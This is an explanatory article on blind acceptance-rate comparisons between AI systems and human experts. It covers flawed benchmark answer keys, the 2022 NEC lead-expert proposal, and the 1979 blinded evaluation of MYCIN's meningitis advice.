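# Blind Acceptance-Rate Comparison of AI Systems and Human Experts

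## Answer keys, expert judgement and blinding

A blind acceptance-rate comparison tests an AI system against human experts. The organisers give each task, say a choice of antibiotic or a fault in a program, to either the AI or a human expert. A second expert then accepts or rejects the result without knowing whether the AI or the human produced it. After many tasks, the organisers compare how often the second expert accepted the AI's work and the human's. Researchers have run tests of roughly this kind since 1979, first in medicine and more recently in software and office work. They far more often compare an AI system's answers with a list of correct ones, which is quicker but does not suit every task.

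Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, an editorial in a medical informatics journal, imagined a computer using its stored description of lupus, an autoimmune disease, to generate a patient with a fever, aching joints, a skin rash and abdominal pain. The answer key is therefore lupus, but a panel of experts who see only these four findings might prefer Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. The findings are too unspecific to settle the matter, and in Miller's view a true expert would decline to name any disease. Marking against the key gives full credit for a lucky guess of lupus and none for declining. Replacing the key with the panel's opinion would give the credit to Lyme disease instead, and declining would still earn none.

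The ground truth of a test is the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. It may be a physical fact, such as the result of a biopsy, or a label that people assigned. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with ground truth attached, and accuracy is the share of those tasks on which a system's answer matches it. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) explains that medical researchers call ground truth the "reference standard". Mermel argues that a study without a proper reference standard should not use the word "accuracy" and should report only agreement with whatever it used instead. If a system in such a study answers "lupus" and this matches the key, the study can report that the system agreed with the key but not that it was correct.

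With an answer key, a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and anyone can repeat the marking. There is little reason to use anything else for a sum or a diagnosis that a biopsy has confirmed. Keys work less well when the labels are wrong, when a task has many good answers, or when the solver (the AI or human producing the answer) knows more than the people who wrote the key.

### Wrong and disputed labels

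The rates of invalid benchmark questions in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, appear to be counts printed as percentages and need correcting before anyone uses them. They run from 2% on a set of school mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The numbers come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), for which reviewers inspected the fifty questions in each of nine benchmarks that a statistical analysis had picked out as most suspicious. Any count out of fifty gives an even percentage, yet the Index prints 9%, 23% and 31%. The highest rate in the original paper is 84%, which is 42 questions out of fifty. Truong also gives the 84% figure in *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, a Stanford HAI article about the same research.

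The corrected rates cover only questions that were already suspected of being faulty. For GSM8K as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 5%. They worked from earlier human annotations that marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and their own reviewer found 16 more. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred AI model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of questions contain errors.

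Coding benchmarks look worse. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The AI receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and the change counts as a fix if it passes hidden tests. Three software engineers vetted each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found 59.4% so flawed that even the most capable human would struggle to pass. OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the rate does not apply to the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is defective.

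OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some have loose tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least one task in ten was both broken and counted as a success.

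The broadest and roughest audit is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 38.4% in professional work and 41.5% in medicine. When Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with three human-compiled lists of faults, between 41% and 58% strictly matched an entry. The lists are incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings are probably real, but the 25.7% figure could still be far from the true rate. The gap between mathematics and medicine is large enough to be more credible.

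Errors of this kind also last, because developers seldom revise a benchmark after release and often build new ones from old questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced mistakes from GSM8K and other sets into later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of the same question.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, and the task was to make it read them. The project's developers had solved the problem with a new function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, but the hidden tests import the function by name. A programmer who writes a correct fix under another name gets an import error, and the tests stop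 before they check whether the fix works. OpenAI found tests tied to a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited.

Even a physics problem, which should have one answer, can be marked wrongly because that answer can take several forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The key gives √6*P*/18. An AI model answered *P*/(3√6), which is equal, but the automatic marker gave it zero. Physicists examined 152 cases that automatic marking had scored as failures, taken from three benchmarks that draw on published exercises. They blamed the question, the key or the marking in 148 cases and the model in four.

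Better marking software can deal with equivalent formulas, but it helps less when several good answers differ in substance. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, where they asked AI agents to write analysis software for experiments on flies. Correctness was rarely yes-or-no, and some solutions differed from the scientist's own for arguably valid reasons. Checking the tasks also revealed bugs in the scientists' reference code that had survived peer review. Several stages had no labels, so Horstmann and colleagues passed an agent if its output fell within a set distance of the scientist's. This works for measurements, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two treatment plans or two legal memos.

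### Solvers better than the key

People who write an answer key score 100% on it by definition. A solver who knows more than they do loses marks whenever its answer differs from theirs, even if the answer is correct. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason for their proposal in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, arguing that accuracy against human labels cannot simply be carried over to systems that exceed human performance.

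Wrong answer keys already distort scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Jais 3* cites a finding that wrong keys in ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam set, limit the practically achievable score to about 96%. Beyond that point, a solver gains marks only by repeating the key's mistakes. To find wrong labels, Land and Bikel collected 114 AI models' answers to about 21,000 questions and looked for questions on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, as judged by an AI model rather than a human expert. One model, built to rate other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This agreement raised its score. The model may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

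A faulty answer key can make a system seem much less able than it is. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists repaired 29 problems or their solutions and discarded one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same marking procedure. On the physics part of a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the corrected set kept only 116 of 202 questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

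To find these faults, the auditors had to look at the task and the solution and judge whether the solution was good, which an answer key is meant to make unnecessary.

### Three jobs for an expert

*Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects* (Hripcsak and Wilcox, 2002) describes three roles for experts in evaluating a medical computer system. An expert can help write the reference answer. For the patient with the fever and rash, several physicians would each make a diagnosis, and the evaluators would combine these into a key. An expert can also be a judge, who decides whether the system's diagnosis is appropriate, with no single right answer fixed beforehand. Or an expert can be a comparison subject, who diagnoses the same patient so that the evaluators can score both the expert and the system.

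These jobs solve different problems. Writing a reference answer supplies a key where none exists, but that key has the same weaknesses as any other. Judging allows for several good answers. A comparison subject helps with a problem that Hripcsak and Wilcox point out, which is that evaluators who can measure performance may still not know whether it is good enough. Giving one person more than one of these jobs causes trouble. A physician who wrote the key will look perfect when scored against it as a comparison subject, and a judge who also solved the tasks is marking their own work.

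A blind acceptance comparison needs both a judge and a comparison subject, and they must be different people. Miller observed that evaluators need some standard to grade comparison subjects against. Here the judge's verdicts serve as that standard, and the judge follows written rules (the approval guidelines) on when to accept a solution.

Miller would have been wary of that arrangement. He advised evaluators to look first for an external standard that does not depend on opinion, and to use expert opinion only when none exists. They could use published cases in which a biopsy, laboratory test or autopsy established the diagnosis, or new patients whom doctors follow until criteria fixed in advance establish it. This is right for diagnosis, where the correct answer often becomes known later and an autopsy report is much better evidence than a blind judge's opinion. Treatment is harder to evaluate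 because, as Miller granted, each patient follows only one course, so nobody sees what another drug would have done. Randomised trials can compare treatments across groups of patients, but they take a long time and need many patients and clinicians. The case for using expert judges is therefore strongest when evaluating treatment.

### Blinding, random assignment and the human baseline

Blinding means not telling the judge who produced each solution. A judge who dislikes machines may reject work they would have accepted from a colleague, and an enthusiast may accept it too easily. Saralajew and colleagues worry mainly about dislike, and cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They propose using an unaware judge, who does not know an AI is taking part. A masked judge knows that some solutions may come from an AI but not which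 ones.

In random assignment, a coin toss or its equivalent decides which solver gets each task. If the organisers chose, they might send routine cases to the AI and difficult ones to the specialist, which would make the AI look better than it is. Over many tasks, random assignment gives both solvers a similar mix of easy and hard work, but twenty tasks may be too few for this.

The acceptance rate is the share of a solver's solutions that the judge accepts, and it means little on its own. Suppose a judge accepts 70 of an AI's 100 treatment plans. The human baseline is the rate at which the same judge, under the same guidelines, accepts plans from practising specialists for similar patients. If that rate is 68%, the AI has roughly matched the specialists, and its low rate reflects hard cases or a strict judge. If it is 95%, the AI is far behind.

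A baseline from another study with different judges is inadequate, because careful reviewers differ in strictness even on the same material. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, software engineers and a team working with AI agents reviewed the same 286 suspect tasks. The engineers judged 249 of them to be broken, while the other team judged 200 to be broken.

A human baseline can also expose unfair rules. Engineers who had never seen the name `get_annotation` would have failed the hidden tests about as often as the AI did, and their low score would have been evidence that the tests were at fault. Horstmann and colleagues suggest a related check, which they did not carry out. Two scientists would do the same task, and the AI would be allowed a margin of error at least as large as the difference between their results.

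## The 2022 proposal for a blind lead expert

Saralajew and colleagues, eight researchers at NEC Laboratories Europe, combined a separate judge, blinding, random assignment and a human baseline into one formal procedure. It needs three parties from the same field. The lead expert, *L*, picks the tasks and judges the solutions. The two solvers are a human expert, *E*, and an AI system, *S*.

The lead expert picks a task and sends it through a fixed channel. It goes to either *E* or *S* at random. The solution comes back in a fixed format, and the lead expert accepts or rejects it under the approval guidelines, without having to solve the task again. The organisers record the verdict for whichever solver did the work, and the cycle repeats with a new task. The solvers never learn the verdicts. The lead expert does not know who solved a task, or even that there is more than one solver. This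 makes the lead expert an unaware judge, which raises a question of consent.

Sending each task to only one solver helps keep the lead expert unaware that there are two. A lead expert who received two answers to the same task might well guess this. The drawback is that *E* and *S* face different tasks, so one of them can do better just by getting easier ones.

Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a leading laboratory, perhaps hired by an authority, that inspects a medical laboratory. The leading laboratory sends specimens anonymously and decides whether to accept the results, without knowing that a human analyses some specimens and a machine analyses the rest. The two acceptance rates then show whether the machine could do the human's job.

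This case is easy because the leading laboratory knows what it sent, so it has something close to an answer key. The researchers' 2023 poster gives a harder case. The reference caption for a photograph mentions a batter about to swing and an umpire looking on, while an AI system's caption is "Two men playing baseball". These captions are as hard to compare by formula as two treatment plans, but a person can look at the photograph and decide whether the shorter caption is acceptable.

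### The two acceptance rates

Let $n_S$ be the number of tasks that went to the AI system and $a_S$ the number of its solutions that the lead expert accepted. Let $n_E$ and $a_E$ be the same counts for the human expert. The acceptance rates are

$$p_S = \frac{a_S}{n_S}, \qquad p_E = \frac{a_E}{n_E}.$$

Saralajew and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- $p_S \ll p_E$: the AI system performs worse than the expert.
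- $p_S \approx p_E$: the AI system behaves like the expert.
- $p_S \gg p_E$: the AI system shows superhuman abilities.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leading laboratory sends 200 specimens, of which 100 go to a technician and 100 to a machine. It accepts 90 of the technician's reports and 81 of the machine's. The human baseline $p_E$ is then 0.90, and the machine's acceptance rate $p_S$ is 0.81. The relative acceptance is $p_S/p_E = 0.81/0.90 = 0.90$.

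The proposal sets no threshold for a large gap, so it is unclear which of the three outcomes this is. Testing 100 tasks each is also too few to be sure that there is a gap at all. The usual 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 19 percentage points in the technician's favour to 1 point in the machine's. With 1,000 tasks each and the same two rates, it would run from 12 to 6 points in the technician's favour, and the machine would clearly be worse.

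Equal acceptance rates also don't show that a system "behaves like the expert." If the laboratory accepted 90 of each solver's 100 reports, the technician might have made small slips in the ten rejected reports, while the machine might have missed serious infections in its ten.

### Ordinary accuracy as a special case

The accuracy score of an ordinary benchmark turns out to be one version of this procedure. Take a dataset $D$ of inputs $x_i$, each with a stored label $y_i$. Human annotators supplied the labels, so Saralajew and colleagues treat the labels as the human expert's solutions: $E(x_i) = y_i$. Now let the lead expert accept an answer only if it is identical to the stored label. The lead expert then accepts everything from *E*, so $p_E = 1$, and relative acceptance becomes

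$$\frac{p_S}{p_E} = p_S = \frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{i=1}^{\#D}[S(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\#D$ is the number of inputs in the dataset, and the square bracket equals 1 if the system's answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is ordinary accuracy. Random assignment has dropped out, since the human answers already exist and the system answers every question. The lead expert no longer needs any expertise either, and a short program could do the job.

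The result changes if the lead expert looks at the inputs instead of the labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system matches the stored label on 90 of 100 images, for an accuracy of 90%. The lead expert rejects five of the stored labels as wrong, so $p_E$ is 0.95. On those five images, the system repeated the wrong label twice and gave the right answer three times. The lead expert therefore accepts 88 of the system's 90 matches and three of its ten mismatches, which makes $p_S$ 0.91 and relative acceptance about 0.96. The system is closer to the human annotators than its accuracy alone would indicate, and the organisers learn which labels are in dispute.

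Saralajew and colleagues call this ratio accuracy "with respect to the lead expert". The name is awkward because the ratio, unlike an ordinary accuracy, can exceed 1. If the lead expert had accepted 97 of the system's answers, the ratio would have been 1.02.

### Descent from the Turing and Feigenbaum tests

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, objected that the judge has to assess many kinds of ability in a single verdict. A machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories would fail if it handled ordinary language badly.

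Feigenbaum's alternative tests only the quality of reasoning in a narrow field. The judge is a member of the US National Academy, say an astrophysicist, who puts problems to a fellow member and to a computer without knowing which is which. The judge can also ask for explanations and theories, as with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the conversation to the jargon of the field, so that everyday language does not matter. They hold the contest in three fields, and the computer meets the challenge if the judge in at least one of them cannot reliably tell it from the human expert.

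Saralajew and colleagues kept the expert judge, the narrow field and the hidden identities, but their judge decides whether a solution is acceptable instead of guessing who produced it. The test yields two acceptance rates, one for the AI system and one for the human experts, rather than a pass or fail result.

The 2022 procedure removes a paradox that Feigenbaum had noticed in his own test. An "ultraintelligent" computer would lose that test because it would offer theories that no human had yet reached, making it easy to tell from an elite scientist. Under the 2022 procedure, the same theories could count in its favour if the lead expert could check them. An odd writing style would also give a computer away in Feigenbaum's test, but in the 2022 procedure it matters only if it affects the verdict.

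The proposal also changes what the judge knows. In Feigenbaum's test, the judge knows that one player is a computer. The same is true in Biessmann and Treu's more recent Turing-style test, in which people try to tell machine explanations from human ones. Saralajew and colleagues object to this feature of Biessmann and Treu's test because they are concerned about bias against machines.

However, the lead expert must judge each task from a single solution, without asking questions. Feigenbaum's judge can follow up a suspicious answer with another question, which a solver that has only learned to sound right is likely to struggle to answer.

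### What the procedure demands of guidelines, format and judge

Acceptance means only that a solution conforms to the approval guidelines, so a lead expert may reject a correct diagnosis because its explanation is poor. Saralajew and colleagues want the guidelines to be as precise as possible, because the judge will use personal taste to decide anything they leave open. In the baseball example, the short caption would pass under a rule that captions must name the main activity but fail under a rule that they must mention everyone in view.

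Guidelines can be too precise. If a rule allows only one answer, the lead expert does no more than an answer key would, and the rule can exclude good work for trivial reasons, as when the SWE-bench tests required a function named `get_annotation`. The guidelines have to rule out bad solutions without listing the good ones. This is hardest for tasks with many good answers, which are also the tasks that most need a judge.

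The procedure also requires a shared language for solutions. Both solvers must be able to express themselves freely in it, and it must not reveal to the lead expert which solver produced a solution. The language may include a way to report that no solution was found, so that the lead expert still has something to judge if the software crashes. Saralajew and colleagues see it as an advantage that this requirement excludes machine explanations that people cannot interpret. But it can also exclude useful output. For example, if a diagnostic system attached a probability to each of forty diseases, which no physician would do, the organisers would have to remove the probabilities, and the acceptance rate would then apply to a reduced version of the system.

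The lead expert need not be able to solve the tasks but must be able to check the solutions. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Experiments can confirm a predicted shape without relying on anyone's opinion, although they take a long time. Checking a solution therefore does not always require the ability to produce it, but a physician who judges a treatment plan usually has no such experiment and can miss a fault that only a better physician would notice.

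Finally, the lead expert has to make an effort. A lead expert who accepts everything makes the two solvers look equally good. One who is careless only some of the time still narrows the gap, because careless approvals raise the weaker solver's acceptance rate more, whether that solver is the human or the AI. Suppose a careful lead expert would accept 90% of the human's solutions and 60% of the AI's. If the lead expert instead approves 40% of all solutions without reading them and judges the rest carefully, the rates rise to 94% and 76%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18.

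As a safeguard, Saralajew and colleagues suggest inserting tasks with known solutions to check whether the lead expert follows the approval guidelines and whether the human solver follows the rules for the task. In the laboratory example, the organisers could add a specimen containing a known bacterium and return a report that names a different one. A lead expert who accepts the report has made a false acceptance, and several of these would cast doubt on all the other verdicts.

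Such checks take little work, and any organiser should include some. They are harder to arrange when the lead expert picks the tasks, because the organisers must add their own without making the expert suspicious. They also work best on questions with clear answers, so a judge may pass all of them and still be unreliable on disputed cases.

### What "superhuman" means here

An AI system counts as superhuman in this procedure if the lead expert accepts its solutions much more often than *E*'s. The result depends heavily on who *E* is. A system with an acceptance rate of 80% has a relative acceptance of 1.23 against a trainee whose rate is 65%, and 0.89 against a specialist whose rate is 90%. The proposal allows *E* to be a group of experts, which reduces the effect of one weak individual, but the result still holds only for that group.

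The verdict is also a yes or no, so a barely adequate solution counts as much as a brilliant one. A system can therefore achieve a higher acceptance rate than human experts by being adequate more consistently, without producing anything a good human could not. A brilliant solution may also be rejected because the lead expert fails to understand it.

A high human baseline also makes a better system's lead difficult to distinguish from luck. If the lead expert accepts 98% of the human's work, even a perfect system can reach a relative acceptance of only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Suppose each solver handles 100 tasks and the lead expert rejects two solutions in all, both from the human. If the solvers were equally good, both rejections would be of the human's work about one time in four.

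When the human baseline is 1, as it is for ordinary accuracy, no system can score above the human. Saralajew and colleagues say their framework can quantify superhuman performance because it always includes a human baseline. In practice, the baseline also has to be well below 1, which calls for harder tasks or stricter guidelines. With a baseline of 0.6, relative acceptance could reach 1.67.

### A test of explanations with colour-blind images

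The second use that Saralajew and colleagues describe is testing whether an AI system's explanations help people check its predictions. For an image classifier, the explanation is often a map highlighting the parts of the image that led to the prediction. The map makes no difference to a judge who can see the answer at a glance, so the researchers looked for judges who would need it.

The 2022 proposal uses handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, redrawn in the style of the dotted plates that Shinobu Ishihara designed to test colour vision. The AI system is a neural network with an added explanation method, such as an occlusion map, which is made by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the prediction changes. The human solver, who has normal colour vision, names the digit and marks where it is. The lead expert has a slight colour vision deficit and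 has to look for a long time to make out the digit.

The lead expert may accept a prediction only after seeing the predicted digit in the image, and the organisers count any late acceptance as a rejection. In the first run, the solutions have no explanations, so both acceptance rates should be low. In the second run, the solutions include explanations, and the rise in each rate measures how useful they are. As a hypothetical example, if both rates start at 20% and rise to 85% with the human's markings and 60% with the machine's maps, the usefulness of the explanations is 65 percentage points for the human and 40 for the machine.

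The design relies on the lead expert being able to read the digits, but only slowly. Ishihara's manual, reproduced from a 2020 copy in Krzywinski's *Ishihara's Tests for Colour Deficiency*, sets a three-second limit for reading a number. But for plate 4, the model for the new images, it describes a misreading rather than a delay: people with normal vision read 29, and those with a red-green deficiency read 70. If the redrawn digits have a similar effect, a lead expert might quickly and confidently reject a correct prediction, and more time would not help. A small pilot study could test whether this happens.

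An explanation might also persuade the lead expert to accept a wrong prediction. For example, a map in the shape of a 3, laid over an 8, might lead the expert to see a 3. The acceptance rate would rise, and the map would seem useful. Since the organisers know the true digits, they could avoid this by counting acceptances of right and wrong predictions separately.

The 2022 paper contains no experimental results. In the 2023 workshop version, Saralajew and colleagues still listed the colour-blind experiment as their next step. On their poster, they nevertheless conclude that machine explanations can be as good as human ones for a colour-blind lead expert. The poster contains no data, so this conclusion is best read as a hypothesis.

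Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had already tested a different way of evaluating explanations, in experiments with 1,150 people reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first study a model's behaviour and then try to predict its output. Saralajew and colleagues object that the result depends on how well a person can simulate the model, so a model might do badly because it is better than people at the task. The objection is reasonable, but it does not replace the experiment missing from their own proposal.

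In *Number Recognition Through Color Distortion Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Henshaw, Dennis and colleagues (2025) put the redrawn digits to another use, training six neural networks to read them. On colour images in the style of plate 4, the networks were right between 90% and 97.5% of the time. An AI solver in the proposed experiment would therefore usually name the correct digit, and most of the uncertainty is about its explanations.

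The most likely implementation of the 2022 proposal is in *A Human-Centric Assessment of the Usefulness of Attribution Methods in Computer Vision*, by Rim, Shaker and colleagues (2024), the same eight people who wrote the proposal. Attribution methods show which parts of an input led to a prediction. The paper studies how useful such explanations are, a narrower subject than the general comparison of AI systems with human experts that the group proposed in 2022.

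## MYCIN's antibiotic advice, judged blind in 1979

More than forty years before the 2022 proposal, researchers at Stanford University ran a test that shared most of its design. They wanted to know whether MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on severe infections, was as good as a specialist. MYCIN first covered bacteraemia, an infection of the blood, and the researchers later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor answered a long series of questions about the patient, and the program applied about 600 if-then rules to work out which organisms were likely and which drugs would treat them. For example, one rule counted a certain kind of rod-shaped bacteria in the blood of a badly burned patient as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

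To build such a program, the researchers had to turn specialists' knowledge into rules. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the developers credit Edward Feigenbaum with naming this work "knowledge engineering". He later proposed the contest between a computer and a member of the National Academy.

MYCIN's developers decided to count its advice as correct if experts agreed with it, even if the experts turned out to be mistaken too. *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984) explains why they did not judge the advice by laboratory findings or the patient's recovery. A doctor with a very sick patient often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. If MYCIN recommended drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then found a rare fifth that no specialist would have expected, the developers saw no sense in calling the advice wrong. Recovery is also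 a poor measure, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others get well on the wrong drug.

### Two evaluations without blinding

Edward Shortliffe ran the first evaluation of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases. Each ran the first case on the computer, then received printouts of the questions and advice for the other 14. They separately assessed steps such as whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered and which drugs to give. Their overall approval rate was just under 75%.

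The developers found this figure hard to interpret. It seemed low for an expert program, and they wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used MYCIN on patients. But the judges had not rated any human's advice, so nobody knew what a good specialist would have scored. The judges also seemed to apply different, perhaps stricter, standards because they knew the advice came from a computer. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and some objected to how long the work took. Critics pointed out that all five judges worked where the team had built MYCIN, and that prescribing habits and drug resistance vary between regions.

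The second evaluation, in the mid-1970s, mainly addressed the practical complaints. The team recruited ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford, paid them a small fee and gave them copies of the patients' charts. Some still took more than a year to return the forms. The team had improved the program considerably in the meantime, but approval was again about 75%.

These judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and some objected to computers as such. One wrote that the machine lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that one would have to see such a patient to judge. But the judge was also working from a chart, and the same objection would apply to any specialist advising from one. Remarks like this are evidence of bias, but they do not show how much that bias lowered MYCIN's approval.

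### Ten prescribers and eight outside judges

The third evaluation added blinding and a human baseline. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records. The physician looked for difficult and varied cases, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. In six of the ten, a microscope had shown no organism in the spinal fluid. The team summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summary without changing the program.

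Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student received the same summaries. Each wrote a prescription for every patient, with no time limit and any reference books they liked. The team added MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the county hospital's doctors had actually given, for a total of ten prescriptions per patient.

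The judges were eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on the treatment of meningitis. For each patient, they read the summary, wrote down their own treatment and then rated the ten prescriptions, which arrived in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were or that one of them was a program. They could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, and the first two ratings counted as acceptance. Each judge rated 100 prescriptions, for a total of 800 judgements.

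Every prescriber prescribed for every patient, so the team did not need the random assignment used in the 2022 procedure. MYCIN's prescription appeared among nine human ones, which gave the judges little reason to suspect a machine. The drawback is that the judges had solved every case themselves and rated each prescription by comparing it with their own answer. A judge who held firmly to that answer would have been grading prescriptions on whether they matched it.

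The approval guidelines also contained little more than the definitions of the three ratings. Each judge had to decide how many drugs a patient should get while the organism was still unknown, and this turned out to matter.

### The acceptance rates

| Prescriber | Acceptances out of 80 | Acceptance rate | Cases accepted by a majority | Cases with an untreated pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
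| Faculty member 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital's doctors | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest acceptance rate of the ten. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, so MYCIN's relative acceptance against the group was 1.17. Against the best faculty member it was only 1.04, with 52 acceptances to 50, so two fewer acceptances would have produced a tie.

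Yu and colleagues used an F test to check whether chance alone could explain the differences between the ten prescribers' average scores. The test compares those differences with the scatter of the judges' scores for each prescriber. The result was F = 3.29, and a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time if all ten were equal. The prescribers therefore differed, but an F test does not show which ones. About half of the variation the test measures between prescribers comes from the medical student.

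Yu and colleagues planned to compare individual pairs of prescribers with Tukey's test, but they don't name any pair that differed significantly. Their totals and F value imply that a significant difference required a gap of about 22 acceptances. MYCIN was 28 ahead of the student but only 18 ahead of the weakest faculty member. The study is good evidence that the judges rated MYCIN's prescribing above a medical student's, but it does not establish that they rated it above any one specialist's. For the faculty as a group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in their favour to 23 points in MYCIN's, and it would be wider if it allowed for the study having only ten patients.

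Yu and colleagues claim that MYCIN compares favourably with the Stanford specialists, which is reasonable if it means they found no sign that MYCIN was worse. The human baseline was demanding, since three of the five faculty members had the qualifications that the team required of its judges.

The baseline also showed that the developers' 90% target had been unrealistic. A majority of judges accepted MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, and the faculty's in 4.4 on average. None of the ten prescribers would have met the target. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, warned evaluators against the "superhuman human" fallacy, the mistake of measuring a machine against a human expert better than any who exists.

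In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the developers conclude that the 75% from the earlier evaluations was better than Stanford's faculty could generally achieve. This does not follow, because the 75% was for bacteraemia, while the faculty's results were for difficult meningitis cases with other judges. Specialists might have scored far more than 55.5% on the bacteraemia cases.

The effect of the blinding is harder to determine. If the earlier judges had marked MYCIN down for being a computer, its approval should have risen once the judges no longer knew. The share of cases in which a majority approved its advice instead went from about 75% to 70%. But the disease, the patients and most of the judges had changed too, so the suspicion that judges held a computer to stricter standards remained untested. However, physicians in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a 2026 study, were about equally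 satisfied with AI answers whether or not the physicians were blinded.

### Rejected prescriptions and missed infections

MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in each it had recommended penicillin alone. In the first, a case of meningococcal meningitis, the judges split evenly. Four had also chosen penicillin, while the other four rejected MYCIN's prescription and wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. In the second, an infection with group B *Streptococcus*, most judges preferred ampicillin and gentamicin together. In the third, an infection with *Listeria*, most also used two drugs.

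Penicillin covered the organism in all three cases. The judges who rejected it seem to have wanted a second drug while the diagnosis was uncertain. The county hospital's doctors had been more cautious still, giving two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one. Extra drugs expose the patient to more side effects and to secondary infections, but doctors can stop them when the laboratory results arrive. Stricter approval guidelines could have settled the matter by requiring or forbidding a second drug, but the organisers would then have been taking sides in a medical dispute.

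Yu and colleagues also checked, independently of the judges, whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the hospital eventually identified. MYCIN, three of the faculty members and the county hospital's doctors passed this check in all ten cases.

The human prescribers often ranked differently on the two standards. The faculty member with the lowest acceptance rate, 42.5%, never missed a treatable organism, while the one with the highest, 62.5%, missed one. Excluding the student, who did badly on both standards, the four prescribers with one miss each had an average acceptance rate of 56.9%, and the five with no misses averaged 55.5%.

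Five of the seven misses concerned one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. The five prescribers responsible gave either no drugs or drugs that do not work against tuberculosis. The other two misses were in two different cases. The student had three misses, so the student must have missed all three patients, and everyone else with a miss must have missed the tuberculosis. That includes the two faculty members whom the judges rated highest. Missing it could lower a prescriber's score by at most eight acceptances out of 80. An effective prescription that every judge considered excessive would have lowered the score by the same amount, although untreated tuberculous meningitis is usually fatal.

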